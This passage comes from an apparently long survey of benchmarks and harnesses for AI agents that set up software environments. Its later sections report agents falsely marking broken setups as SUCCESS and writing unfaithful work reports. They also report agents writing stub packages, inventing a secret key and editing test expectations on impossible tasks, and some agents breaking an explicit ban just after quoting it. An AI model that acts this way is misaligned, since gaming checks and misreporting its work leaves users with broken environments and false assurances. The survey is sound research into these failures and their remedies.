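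Tang and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the failed monitoring runs failed because the agent did not gather enough evidence: it took a single reading when it should have watched continuously (37%), took readings too far apart (11%), or answered without finishing the diagnosis (26%). In the remaining 26%, the agent collected the right measurements but misread them or did not analyse them. One agent recorded processor use, memory and open files in three logs, but the first log it opened filled its context, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The agent then blamed the processor without opening the other two logs.

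In fourteen longer tasks, the agent had to repair a build, find a problem in the running program, fix the code and write a test. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-mini repaired the build in 19 of their 28 attempts but found the runtime problem in only 8, and neither completed a whole task.

These low scores are compatible with the good monitoring results in *FDE-Bench* because the tasks are different. Ding and colleagues asked agents to set up monitoring, which mostly means writing configuration files. Tang and colleagues asked them to interpret measurements from a faulty server, and chose faults that produce no crash or error message. The scores therefore reflect an especially difficult kind of diagnosis, and they come from models that were already several releases old by the time of *FDE-Bench*.

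### With an engineer or a stronger model

Ding and colleagues also asked one junior engineer, who had not worked on the benchmark, to attempt 25 of the *FDE-Bench* tasks by directing Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5. The engineer solved 23 (92%), while Sonnet 5 alone had solved 18 (72%). The engineer did better on six of the seven tasks where the results differed, but this could still be chance (p = 0.125). Some of the improvement may also come from Claude Code, which gives the model more tools than the benchmark's own harness does. Nobody recorded how long the engineer took.

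Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, did better than the seven without human help. In July 2026, Ding and colleagues gave it earlier versions of twelve tasks, and it solved eleven. No record remains of how they chose the twelve, so the result doesn't predict a score on the whole benchmark. The twelve were not all easy, though, and across this set and a few extra attempts, Opus 5 solved four of the ten tasks that all seven models had failed.

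The one failure among the twelve came partly from the task description, which did not mention that the grader would download the finished image from a registry, a server that stores images. Opus 5 had built a working image, but the grader's download failed. The engineer, working separately, solved the same task, as did three of the seven models.

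## Trial, error and recovery on a changing machine

Each setup command may change packages, system files, settings or services, and the next command runs on the machine as the last one left it. A programmer can undo a bad edit to source code exactly by restoring the old version from the repository, but a machine keeps no such history. An agent therefore has to recover from its own mistakes as well as from the project's faults.

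### How an early forced install causes a later failure

Many commands have an opposite, but it often undoes only part of the change. If pip upgrades `arrays` while installing `plotter`, uninstalling `plotter` leaves `arrays` upgraded. Undoing some other changes, such as deleting a configuration file or converting a database to a newer format, requires a copy made beforehand.

A harmful command can also look like a success. Suppose an agent is setting up tidelog with the invented packages from the section on versions, where the only valid combination was plotter 1, harmonics 1 and arrays 1:

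| Step | Action | What the agent sees | State of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `pip install plotter` | Success | plotter 2 and arrays 2 |
| 2 | `pip install --no-deps harmonics` | Success | harmonics 1, compiled for arrays 1, next to arrays 2 |
| 3 | `python -c "import harmonics"` | Success | Unchanged; the compiled part has not loaded |
| 4 | Start PostgreSQL and create the database | Success | Service running |
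| 5 | `python -m tidelog report` | An empty report | Unchanged |
| 6 | Run the tests | `undefined symbol` in the forecast tests | Unchanged |

The option `--no-deps` forces the installation by making pip ignore harmonics' requirements. The mistake is in step 2, but nothing fails until step 6, and the error message refers to a compiled function rather than a package version. An agent might respond by reinstalling the compiler, which would change the machine further without helping. If it installs arrays 1 instead, the forecasts work but the charts break. The right repair is `pip install plotter harmonics`, which makes pip apply both packages' version limits together.

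Real runs follow the same pattern. In the DataHub case from the first section, the wrong version of Node caused a failure seven steps later. Li and colleagues show that if an agent starts its recovery at the failed command, it spends twelve steps cleaning up and retrying.

### SetupBench and its early scores

Agents handled this kind of work badly when Arora and colleagues published SetupBench in July 2025. The benchmark tested OpenHands, a general coding agent, on 93 tasks covering seven language ecosystems and five database engines. The agent succeeded on 38.9% to 57.4% of the repository tasks and 20.0% to 53.3% of the local database tasks.

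Between 38% and 89% of the agents' actions were unnecessary compared with the best human approach. Some agents also invented task constraints. Others made changes that did not persist, for example by setting a variable only in their own terminal session.

These scores are now out of date. Li and colleagues ran their own agent, HerAgent, three times on each of SetupBench's 54 repository tasks. With GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, it solved 90.7% of the tasks at least once and averaged 72.8% per run.

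With the older GPT-4.1, Li and colleagues report 70.4% for HerAgent and 46.3% for OpenHands, a lead of 24 points. But HerAgent's score counts more than one attempt per task, and its average for a single run was 58.6%. If OpenHands had one attempt per task, about half of the lead came from the extra attempts.

### Finding an error and fixing it

An overall success rate doesn't show whether an agent failed to understand a problem or understood it but failed to fix it. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two failures in *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*. Their benchmark, EnConda-Bench, which they presented at ICLR 2026, contains 4,201 README files with planted errors.

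The researchers started with 323 repositories whose instructions worked and had Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro insert mistakes, such as a wrong version, a misspelled path or two steps in the wrong order. A weaker model, GPT-4.1-mini, then followed the altered instructions, and the researchers dropped any error that did not stop it. They chose a weak model because a strong one might have corrected the mistakes without comment.

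Each agent had to identify the errors, suggest fixes and write a working setup script. The table gives the results for Claude 4 Sonnet in five settings:

| Harness | Error described correctly | Correct fix suggested | Finished environment works |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one answer, no tools) | 45.1% | 28.5% | 3.1% |
| Installamatic (setup agent) | 50.7% | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| SWE-agent | 52.4% | 34.5% | 9.4% |
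| OpenHands | 54.2% | 36.1% | 10.6% |
| Repo2Run | 52.2% | 47.3% | 22.9% |

Kuang and colleagues conclude that agents can locate errors but struggle to turn feedback into working fixes. The comparison between OpenHands and Repo2Run supports this because the same model described errors about equally well in both harnesses but suggested many more correct fixes in Repo2Run.

The drop from the third column to the fourth is weaker evidence that carrying out fixes is a separate difficulty. The files contain 2.25 errors on average, and an agent usually has to fix all of them. If it fixes each error 47.3% of the time, independently of the others, it will fix both errors in a file with two about 22% of the time, which is close to Repo2Run's 22.9%. Kuang and colleagues don't score planning separately either, and measure it only through the finished environment.

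### What agents do after a failed command

*DeployBench*, the benchmark of research code, reports what agents did after a command failed. Five models made 255 attempts in OpenHands, of which 74 succeeded. Agents read logs or files, or changed the command before retrying, after 52.9% of failed commands in successful runs and 36.3% in failed runs. They repeated the command or kept waiting in 41.0% of cases in successful runs and 56.9% in failed runs.

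This could mean that careful diagnosis causes success, or that the successful runs had easier tasks, which tend to produce clearer errors. Successful runs had about 6 failed commands each and unsuccessful runs about 13, so the two groups probably did not face equally hard problems.

GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced 50 of the 74 successful runs but only 52 of the 181 failed ones, so the gap may partly reflect how the better models behave. Part of the gap also comes from how the harness, OpenHands, reports slow commands. It stops waiting for a command after a while unless the model sets a longer limit, and *DeployBench* counts this as repeating or waiting. GPT-5.3-Codex set a limit on every command, while Gemini 3.1 Pro set one on only 2%.

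To settle the question, researchers would have to change how an agent responds to errors while keeping the model and the tasks the same. The closest experiments remove the chance to respond. *BootstrapAgent* (2026) tested its setup agent with repairs switched off, so that the first script had to work. The success rate fell from 95.9% to 26.2% on the largest of three sets of repositories, and by 66 and 55 percentage points on the other two. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) reports a similar result for an agent called SetupAgent, which produced 44 working environments with repeated attempts at improvement and 11 without.

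Responding to errors therefore clearly causes success. The particular responses *DeployBench* counts have not been shown to explain the gap, and much of it is probably a symptom.

### Rolling back one command or a whole stage

Several research groups have tried to make recovery easier by changing the harness. An early example is *Repo2Run* (2025), whose agent works roughly as follows:

1. Save a snapshot of the container.
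2. Run the next command.
3. If the command succeeds, record it. If it fails, restore the snapshot.
4. Repeat until the project's tests can run.
5. Turn the recorded commands into a Dockerfile.

A half-finished installation therefore leaves nothing behind, and the Dockerfile contains only commands that worked. But the method can undo only commands that report a failure. In the tidelog example, the forced install reports success, so Repo2Run would keep it. According to Li and colleagues, rollback improved Repo2Run's results by only 3.1%.

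HerAgent works with larger units:

1. Divide the setup into blocks by purpose, such as system packages, the language runtime or project dependencies.
2. Run a block and a short check written for it. If both succeed, save a snapshot.
3. If either fails, try a fix, add it to the block's script, and run the block again from the previous snapshot.
4. If no fix works, choose the earlier block that most likely caused the failure, restore the snapshot from before that block, and continue from there.
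5. Run all the blocks again in a clean container.

Li and colleagues give the example of Apache Cassandra, a database. The agent was preparing the test tools in the fifth block when a Cassandra command failed. It traced the cause to the third block, where it had installed a Python package from source code. It went back to the snapshot from before that block, installed a released version of the package instead, and ran the later blocks again.

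The researchers also tested weaker versions of HerAgent on the 54 SetupBench repositories, all with GPT-5.4:

| Version | Repositories set up |
|---|---|
| Full HerAgent | 90.7% |
| One command at a time, with fixes saved to the script | 77.8% |
| One command at a time, with rollback | 53.7% |
| Blocks divided at arbitrary points | 48.1% |
| One long script, rewritten after each failure | 46.3% |
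| Blocks, but fixes not saved to the script | 25.9% |

Rolling back single commands did much worse than repairing the machine in place and recording the repair, which fits Repo2Run's small gain. Going back to an earlier block cannot explain much of HerAgent's lead either, because HerAgent did this in only two SetupBench cases. It did so 20 times across four benchmarks, and 14 of those cases ended in success, so going back seems to be a useful last resort for a rare problem.

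Saving fixes made the largest difference. Without saved fixes, HerAgent got through all its blocks for 66.7% of the repositories, but produced a script that worked when rerun from the start for only 37.0% of all repositories. Arora and colleagues observed the same problem of lost settings, where a machine can work because of a change that nobody recorded.

### SetupX's snapshots and stored fixes

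Zhou and colleagues give their agent, SetupX, more control over when to go back, along with a database of fixes from earlier projects. It follows these steps after an error:

1. Summarise the situation and search the database for similar problems.
2. Rank the ten closest entries and have a language model choose up to three.
3. Save a snapshot on top of a stack of earlier ones, then try a fix.
4. Keep the result if the fix works, or restore the snapshot if it does not.
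5. If several earlier fixes turn out to have led nowhere, remove any number of snapshots from the stack and continue from an older state.

The ranking takes into account how often a fix has worked before:

score = similarity × (1 + successes ÷ uses) × bonus

The bonus is 1.5 for an entry with at least five uses and a success rate of 20% or more, 0.6 if the rate is below 10% after five uses, and 1 otherwise. The advice on Poetry lock files from the section on versions had 37 successes in 63 uses, so SetupX multiplies its similarity by 1.59 × 1.5, or about 2.4. A new entry would need more than twice the similarity to the current problem to rank above it.

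A language model decides whether a fix succeeded by reading at most five of the steps that followed it, which may be too few. In the DataHub case, seven steps passed between the wrong installation and the failure, so this check could have recorded the installation as a success and made SetupX more likely to recommend it.

Zhou and colleagues compared eight systems, all running the model qwen3.5-plus, on 100 Python repositories. SetupX set up 92% of them. Claude Code, the best of the competing systems, set up 73%, and ExecutionAgent, a specialised setup agent, set up 59%. The Claude Code figure is for Anthropic's harness running a Qwen model, so it doesn't measure how well Claude models set up software. The researchers' own system of AI judges also decided what counted as success, and SetupX runs a similar check while it works.

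They then changed parts of SetupX:

| Version | Model | Repositories set up |
|---|---|---|
| Without stored fixes | qwen3.5-plus | 82% |
| Stored fixes, chosen by similarity and past success only | qwen3.5-plus | 86% |
| Stored fixes, chosen by a language model | qwen3.5-plus | 92% |
| Stored fixes, chosen by a language model | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% |

The stored fixes seem to add ten points, but only if SetupX picks the right ones. When the researchers added misleading entries to the database and removed the step where a language model chooses among them, SetupX scored 81%, slightly worse than with no database. These results also come from single runs, and HerAgent's success rate on some benchmarks varied by more than 20 points between runs with the same model, although most of its runs were closer together.

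The table does not show how much the snapshots help. SetupX saves a snapshot when it tries a stored fix, so the version without stored fixes may have had none to return to. Some of the ten points could therefore come from rollback.

*EnvPilot* also describes a store of past fixes, which began with 667 entries that each list a problem, its solution and the commands to run. Before starting work, EnvPilot searches the store, using the project's files to predict what might go wrong. This could help prevent early mistakes that are hard to trace later. EnvPilot set up 75% of 112 projects in nine languages.

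### BootstrapAgent's reusable setup files

BootstrapAgent saves what it learns about a project inside the project itself, so that the next agent doesn't have to start again. It writes a folder called `.bootstrap` with a setup script, a script that diagnoses problems, a short test and notes on known failures. The procedure is:

1. Read the README, configuration files and CI scripts, and write a plan that records the evidence for each decision.
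2. Write the scripts and run them in a container.
3. After a failure, make the smallest change that the error message supports, and continue in the same container.
4. Reject any change that makes the final test easier to pass.
5. Once everything works, run the scripts again in a new container.

Continuing in the same container cut the median time per repository by 30% to 43%, because the agent does not have to reinstall everything after each small change. The last step catches setups that worked only because of something left over from an earlier attempt. Such cases were uncommon, and leaving out the last step lowered the success rate by 0.8 to 5 points. Across 212 repositories, the check in step 4 caught 11 attempts to weaken the test.

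With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, BootstrapAgent succeeded on 197 of the 212 repositories (92.9%), compared with 179 reported for HerAgent. But the agent writes the tests used to judge its success, so this result is weaker evidence than a score from independent tests would be.

The saved files help later agents. Fu and colleagues had Claude Code set up the same projects with and without them, and the median time fell from 346 to 250 seconds. BootstrapAgent took a median of 24.6 minutes to produce the files, so about 15 later agents would have to use them to make up that time. That is plausible for a popular project or a company's main product, but less so for code that one person runs once. Someone also has to keep the files up to date, or they will mislead later agents.

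### EnvAgent's division of labour

*EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several agents. One reads the repository, another examines the hardware, a third writes a plan, and a fourth writes a Dockerfile. Ordinary code then builds the Dockerfile and records the result. If something goes wrong, another agent summarises the problem and the Dockerfile goes back for revision. This repeats until the Dockerfile works or the system stops trying.

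Cheng and colleagues tested EnvAgent on 54 repositories with four models and compared it with Codex and Claude Code running the same models. EnvAgent produced a working image for an average of 43.5 repositories, against 23.5 for the other two harnesses. They chose weaker models, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 3.5, because a strong model can make up for a poor harness.

The comparison is not a fair test of using several agents, though, because the researchers asked Codex and Claude Code only to inspect the machine and write a Dockerfile. These runs took between 23 and 84 seconds on average, too short for much building and repairing, while EnvAgent's took between 12 and 43 minutes. The result mostly shows the value of building the image and correcting the errors, which a single agent can also do if asked. The extra work also raised the average cost per repository with Claude Opus 4 from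 $0.58 to $10.50.

### PIPer's training for setup

In *PIPer*, Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025) changed the model instead of the harness. To get better setup scripts from a model small enough to run on a personal computer, they trained Qwen3-8B in two stages.

In the first stage, the model learned to imitate 2,500 scripts by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, all of which had run without an error. The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. Running every script in its own container would have been slow, so GPT-4.1 read each script and predicted what would happen. The reward was:

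- −1 if the model produced no script;
- 0 if GPT-4.1 expected the script to fail;
- otherwise 1 − n/100, but never less than 0, where n is the number of imports that GPT-4.1 expected to remain unresolved.

A script that left one import unresolved would earn 0.99, even though the benchmark would count it as a failure. This scoring rewards partial progress but adds very little for installing the last missing package.

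Within five attempts, the original Qwen3-8B set up 32 of the 420 repositories in Repo2Run's benchmark, and the trained model set up 103. GPT-5 set up 106. Most of the improvement came from imitation, the first stage of training, after which the model already set up 98. An earlier workshop paper on the project, *Advancing Environment Setup LLMs through Online Reinforcement Learning*, reports a 690% gain, but from a low base. On 329 harder repositories, the model went from setting up about 2 to 15.8.

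PIPer writes its whole script at once and never sees an error message, so its training did not include recovering from errors. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 80 command-line tasks in which the model works step by step, it solved 4 tasks after training, compared with 8 before. The numbers are small, but they provide no evidence that training a model to write better scripts also improves its ability to recover from mistakes.

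### How much depends on the harness

The harness matters most when it determines whether a model gets any feedback. In the PIPer experiments, GPT-4o set up 67 of the 420 repositories (16%) when it had to write each script without running anything. Inside Repo2Run, the same model set up 86% of them. The comparison is rough because the starting environments differed, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

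The differences are smaller among harnesses that already provide feedback. On the SetupBench repositories, replacing OpenHands with HerAgent raised GPT-4.1's success rate by about 12 points per run, assuming OpenHands had one attempt. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.4 inside HerAgent added another 14 points, so the harness and the model contributed about equally on these repositories.

The harness probably matters less with better models, as Cheng and colleagues assumed when they chose weak models for their comparison. SetupX did no better with Claude Opus 4.6 than with the cheaper Qwen model, but it had the stored fixes in both cases. Zhou and colleagues do not report a run of Opus 4.6 without the fixes, which would show whether a strong model does as well without them.

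Tests of cut-down versions of HerAgent show that a poor harness can still hold back a fairly recent model. With GPT-5.4, success fell from 90.7% to 46.3% when the agent had to rewrite one long script after every failure. However, a general coding agent such as Codex can already repair one step at a time. None of these studies ran the strongest models of late 2026 in several good harnesses on the same tasks, so the remaining advantage of a specialised harness is unknown.

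Li and colleagues classified 904 of HerAgent's failures and attributed 63% to missing or conflicting dependencies. Rollback can return the machine to a clean state, but the agent still has to find out which package or version the project needs.

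## How agents decide that the setup is finished

An agent can repair a failed setup only if it notices the failure. Most harnesses let the model decide when the setup is finished, and the model ends the run by calling a "finish" tool or sending a closing message. If it stops too soon, the user gets a broken environment, often with a report that everything works.

### DeployBench and its runbooks

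The most detailed evidence comes from *DeployBench*, published in June 2026. Its 51 tasks use research software from 2008 to 2025, with 25 tasks in machine learning, 19 in computer systems and 7 in scientific computing. For each task, the agent received a paper, its code and a new virtual machine running Ubuntu 22.04. It had 10 to 60 minutes, depending on the task, to install everything directly on the machine, without Docker, run a simple test and write a "runbook", a file that explained the setup and gave its status as SUCCESS, PARTIAL or FAILED.

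A hidden verifier then ran a shortened version of an experiment from the paper, such as a single round of training. It searched the logs for common errors, such as a missing package or a crash, and then checked for the output that experiment should produce. The researchers wrote a setup script for each of the 51 tasks, and all the scripts passed, so no task was impossible.

Five models made one attempt at each task:

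| Model | Tasks solved | Runs the agent ended itself | Of these, passed | Of these, failed but reported SUCCESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.0% | 31 | 19 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.1% | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.5% | 28 | 13 | 15 |
| Grok 4.20 | 11.8% | 32 | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 7.8% | 45 | 3 | 17 |
| All five | 29.0% | 161 | 59 | 60 |

Agents ended 102 of the 181 failed runs themselves, while another 52 ran out of time and 27 reached the step limit. A search for common errors would have missed many of the failures, since 99 of the runs failed only the check written for the specific experiment.

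Agents ended 102 failed runs themselves, 60 with a runbook marked SUCCESS and 32 with one marked PARTIAL. The researchers count both as mismatches with the verifier, which seems too strict for the PARTIAL reports. Only 1 of the 33 runs that ended with a PARTIAL report passed, so that label was a reliable warning, while SUCCESS was much less informative. Agents also ended 59 runs with working setups, one of them marked PARTIAL, so at most 58 SUCCESS reports were true and 60 were false.

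The three strongest models, GPT-5.3-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ended 32 failed runs themselves and reported SUCCESS in every one. This may partly be a selection effect, because a capable agent that notices a fault keeps working until it fixes it or runs out of time, so the failed runs it ends itself are mostly those where it missed the fault. GPT-5.4-Mini more often gave up early, and its failed runs averaged 5.8 minutes, compared with 10.2 for its successful ones.

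In 86 of the 102 runs, the researchers judged that the agent had run a meaningful check before stopping, such as a script or training command. In the other 16, the agent had only imported a package, printed a help text, run a toy example or written the runbook. But the boundary between these groups is loose, as one of the "meaningful" checks shows.

### The AdaLoRA run

AdaLoRA is a 2023 method for adapting a language model to a new task by training a small number of added values. GPT-5.3-Codex read the AdaLoRA paper and repository, created a Python environment, and installed PyTorch and the project's library, loralib. It then wrote a short test that used one component of loralib in a toy model. When the test passed, the agent reported SUCCESS and stopped.

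The verifier ran `run_glue.py`, the repository's script for the paper's experiment, which trains the language model DeBERTa on a standard set of language tasks. The researchers had cut the run to 64 examples and three training steps. The run failed with `ModuleNotFoundError: huggingface_hub` because the agent had never installed the packages that the script, unlike the toy model, needs to load language models.

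The instructions may have encouraged this mistake. They called for "a simple smoke test", a quick check that the program runs at all, and ruled out running the full experiments. A test on a toy model arguably meets that request. But the agent also had instructions to install the dependencies and download any models and data for a user who would run experiments later. The agent could reasonably choose a small test, but it had no good reason to treat it as evidence about a script it had not tried. Running `run_glue.py` on a few examples would have exposed the missing package.

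### False claims in ResearchEnvBench

In ResearchEnvBench, their benchmark of 44 machine-learning projects, Wang and colleagues had each agent fill in a structured report with the location of Python, the versions of important packages, and what the environment could do, such as train on several graphics cards. They counted a claim as false when hidden checks contradicted it.

Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex made 4 false claims, NexAU with DeepSeek-V3.1-Nex-N1 made 16, Claude Code with GLM-4.7 made 18, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 made 20. Of these 58 claims, 55 concerned what the environment could do. In the nano-vllm project, an agent reported that the program was ready to run a language model, but the first check failed because the compiled extension FlashAttention was missing. Wang and colleagues found that agents often inferred success from a clean installation log without running anything.

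Codex's environments failed 66 of the 148 checks that ran code, more than the other three agents' environments, which failed between 59 and 62. When Wang and colleagues read the reports, they found that Codex often entered "null", meaning no answer, where the other agents claimed success. The count includes only false claims, so an agent that left every field empty would score zero, the best possible result.

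An empty field is still more useful than a false claim, because the user then knows to check. A fairer score would also count how often an agent confirmed what worked, since a user who has to check everything gains little from the report.

### How much noticing a failure is worth

A simple model shows why these reports matter. Suppose each attempt at a setup succeeds with probability s, and the agent notices a failed attempt with probability d and starts again. An attempt can then end in three ways:

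- It succeeds, with probability s.
- It fails and the agent does not notice, with probability (1 − s)(1 − d). The agent hands over a broken environment.
- It fails and the agent notices, with probability (1 − s)d. The agent is back where it started.

If P is the probability that the agent eventually hands over a working environment, then P = s + (1 − s)d × P. Solving for P gives:

P = s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − d))

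If an agent's attempts succeed half the time (s = 0.5) and it notices 40% of its failures, it ends with a working environment 62.5% of the time. If it notices 90%, that rises to 90.9%, although the agent is no better at setting up software. An agent that notices only 40% of its failures would have to succeed on about 86% of first attempts to match this. Noticing 90% instead of 40% raises the average number of attempts only from 1.25 to about 1.8.

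The same reasoning can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose a user accepts every *DeployBench* setup that the agent declared finished and retries every run that hit a limit. GPT-5.3-Codex would end up with a working environment 61% of the time (19 of 31) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 80% (20 of 25), even though Codex solved slightly more tasks in one attempt.

These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is unrealistic because an agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again. In *DeployBench*, all five models failed the same 19 tasks. Suppose an agent can never solve 19 of 51 tasks, and solves the others often enough to average 50% overall. Raising d from 0.4 to 0.9 then raises its final success rate from 54% to only 61%, compared with 62.5% to 90.9% if attempts were independent. On the 19 tasks it can't solve, better detection only makes the agent try more times before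 it hands over a broken environment.

The model also assumes that whether an agent notices a failure is unrelated to what caused it. In the AdaLoRA run, the agent overlooked packages that the experiment needed, then made the same mistake in its test, which did not require them. Another attempt by the same agent might well repeat both errors. A different agent, or a test written by someone else, would be more likely to catch the problem.

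Finally, the formula ignores false alarms and time limits. In 15 of the 74 successful *DeployBench* runs, the agent was still working when it hit a limit, but the environment passed anyway. A user who retried those runs would have thrown away a working setup. Each retry also has to start on a clean machine, or the damage from one attempt carries over to the next.

### Whether newer models judge their work better

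These two benchmarks tested older models, and there is little evidence about how newer ones report on setup. Studies of other tasks suggest that the problem remains. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents wrote for real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of 339 claims that users challenged and agents then took back, 69% overstated the success of the work.

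*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, by asking them to review sets of files and recording which files each agent opened. In 68% of runs, the agent did not open every file. In 53% of those incomplete runs, it falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 28% it did not mention the unopened files.

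File review may bring out this behaviour more than setup does, because an unread file produces no error message, whereas an agent that sets up software can run the program and see whether it works. The robot-control tasks in *CodeActionBench* (2026) also give feedback, and agents had better results on them. An agent based on OpenAI's Astra model wrongly claimed success in 15% of its failed attempts, and two agents based on Claude Opus did so in 27% and 34%. The agents correctly reported between 88% and 98% of their successes.

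### Setups that cannot succeed

If a setup is impossible, s is zero, so retrying cannot help. The only good outcome is for the agent to stop and report that the setup is impossible. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Robin Matter, Uppsala University, November 2026) tested whether agents do this.

Matter wrote four small Python projects, each of which needed an invented package that the agent could not obtain. One package was on a private server that required a password, and another was available only on a company's network. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake package or changed the tests, which Matter calls fabrication. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) had already used the same idea for programming tasks, where any success on an impossible task meant the model had cheated.

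Matter first tested the agents Repo2Run and SetupX without a rule against fake packages, using several models, including GPT-4o, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek V4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. In almost every run, the agent tried to install the package, failed, and wrote a stub, a fake package with just enough code to pass the tests. Both harnesses accepted the result as a success.

In the SetupX prompt that Zhou and colleagues published, the agent chooses among six actions, none of which lets it report that a setup is impossible. It may choose "finish" only after a successful check, with the message "environment setup complete".

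Matter also altered four real projects. SetupX restored the missing parts of three of them from public sources, which was the right solution. In the fourth, the chatbot framework nonebot2, Matter added a test that needed a secret key. The agent searched for the key, tried to guess it, and then invented one. It wrote a package that returned the invented key, and it changed the test's expected result to match.

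### A rule in the prompt

Matter then told SetupX, running on Qwen3.5-Plus, not to write its own replacement for a missing dependency and to report instead that the environment could not be configured. The agent fabricated the package in all 16 runs without this rule and in 15 of 24 runs with it. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.005), but the agent still broke the rule in most runs.

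The effect may also be weaker than it looks. A later experiment showed the agent the project's contributor guide at the first step. The agent fabricated the package in all 12 runs when the rule was in the prompt, and in 9 of 12 when the rule was in the guide. When the agent had to open the guide itself to find the rule, it fabricated the package in 21 of 24 runs, often without reading the guide.

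Some agents broke the rule just after referring to it. One noted that it was not allowed to write a stub, then created the package anyway and called this "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". Another quoted the rule, recognised that it should report a failure, and then decided that it was only "providing the missing dependency that the project requires". Matter points out that these notes, which the agents wrote before acting, may not give their actual reasons.

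### A clear way to stop

Matter built MinimalSetupAgent to test remedies separately. Its only tools are a command line and a "finish" tool that accepts an explanation. The remedies came mostly from earlier work on programming tasks. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models programming problems whose tests were faulty. A written policy against cheating and a tool for reporting faults together reduced cheating from 23.6% of runs to 5.3%, and the models solved about as many problems as before.

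The table shows how many of 16 runs ended in fabrication, with eight runs on each of two impossible projects:

| Added to MinimalSetupAgent | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy that also bans stand-ins | 14 | 3 |
| Policy that also bans stand-ins, and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
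| Direct ban in the prompt, with an instruction to stop | 3 | 0 |
| Direct ban, instruction to stop, and a reporting tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

The reporting tool alone had no effect, and neither model used it. In Gomez's experiments, it had reduced cheating from 23.6% to 15.0%. The results differ possibly because the models may not have treated a stub as a problem to report. Their behaviour changed most when the instructions explicitly mentioned stand-ins.

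The direct ban reduced fabrication by Qwen3.5-Plus to 3 of 16 runs, but the other 13 continued until they reached the 60-step limit. With the reporting tool added, 15 of 16 runs ended in a report of failure. The tool clearly helped the agent stop, but the further fall in fabrication from 3 runs to 0 could be chance (p = 0.11). The harness also ended the run as soon as the agent filed a report. Matter added this stop because some agents had kept working after filing a report and could still write a stub.

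Sixteen runs without fabrication are also limited evidence that an agent doesn't fabricate packages. An agent that fabricates them in 17% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of 16 clean runs in a row.

### What carried over to Repo2Run and SetupX

Matter then added the best combination to both existing agents, using only Qwen3.5-Plus. The first version offered the report as one more text command in the harness's existing format. The second turned every action into a native tool call, a structured request in a format that the model's provider supports directly. The table again gives the number of fabricated setups out of 16:

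| Version | Repo2Run | SetupX |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 15 |
| Remedy added as text | 16 | 7 |
| Remedy added, all actions as native tool calls | 13 | 0 |
| Native tool calls and MinimalSetupAgent's prompt | 0 | Not tested |

The same words had very different effects in different harnesses. Repo2Run's prompt strongly emphasises passing the tests, and the harness repeats that goal after every step. Fabrication stopped only when Matter replaced the prompt and removed the reminder at the same time, so it is unclear which change was responsible. The new prompt was also shorter, which may have helped.

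A remedy like this could make agents give up on setups that are difficult but possible. Every agent set up the control project without reporting a problem, but there was only one such project, and its documentation explained how to prepare it. Real projects often have a package that seems unavailable until someone finds its new name or address, and nobody has tested whether these agents would keep looking. *AgentAbstain* (2026) notes that capability benchmarks measure completion and that benchmarks of tool use rarely reward stopping, so a developer who relies on them would learn little about how well an agent judges when to stop.

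The choice of models also limits the conclusions. Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna are not the strongest available, and Matter chose Luna because Gomez had already reported that it cheated less with such remedies. Stronger models may not behave better, since *ImpossibleBench* found in 2025 that they generally cheated more. According to Matter's summary, telling GPT-5 to stop and report contradictory tests reduced its cheating there from 92% to 1% on simple tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on tasks in whole repositories. Letting it ask a person for help reduced its cheating on the repository tasks to 9%.

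### Whether a stub is deceit

Writing a stub can be legitimate. Programmers often replace a payment service or a remote database with a stand-in to test the rest of a program. MinimalSetupAgent's basic prompt asked the agent to make the tests run and pass, and nothing in the original projects prohibited replacements, so an agent could reasonably conclude that the user wanted a stub. The large effect of an explicit ban fits this reading, particularly for GPT-5.6 Luna, which stopped fabricating packages when told not to.

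Misunderstanding the request explains other results less well. In one experiment, Matter asked the agent only to configure the environment and report whether the tests passed. The agent still fabricated the package in all 24 runs on impossible projects, just as it did when asked to make the tests pass. The agents that mentioned the ban and then broke it cannot have misunderstood the request in this way either. Changing the expected result in the nonebot2 test is even harder to defend, because the test then compared the agent's invented key only with itself.

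It also matters whether the replacement does the same job as the missing code. In the SILT case from the section on native code, *DeployBench* rightly counted the setup as a success, because GPT-5.3-Codex's replacement header used standard functions that did the same job as the missing ones. But an agent that has never seen a company's private package cannot reproduce what the package does. The agent's stub may pass the tests, but the program will not work on real data.

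Whether an agent deceives the user also depends on what it tells them, which Matter's counts do not measure. A run on an impossible project counts as cheating if the tests pass, whatever the agent writes in its final explanation. An agent that clearly said it had written a stub would count the same as one that reported a normal installation, even though it had given the user a usable test environment and an honest warning. Matter has published the results of all the runs, so another researcher could count how many explanations mentioned the stub.

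## How setup tests are scored

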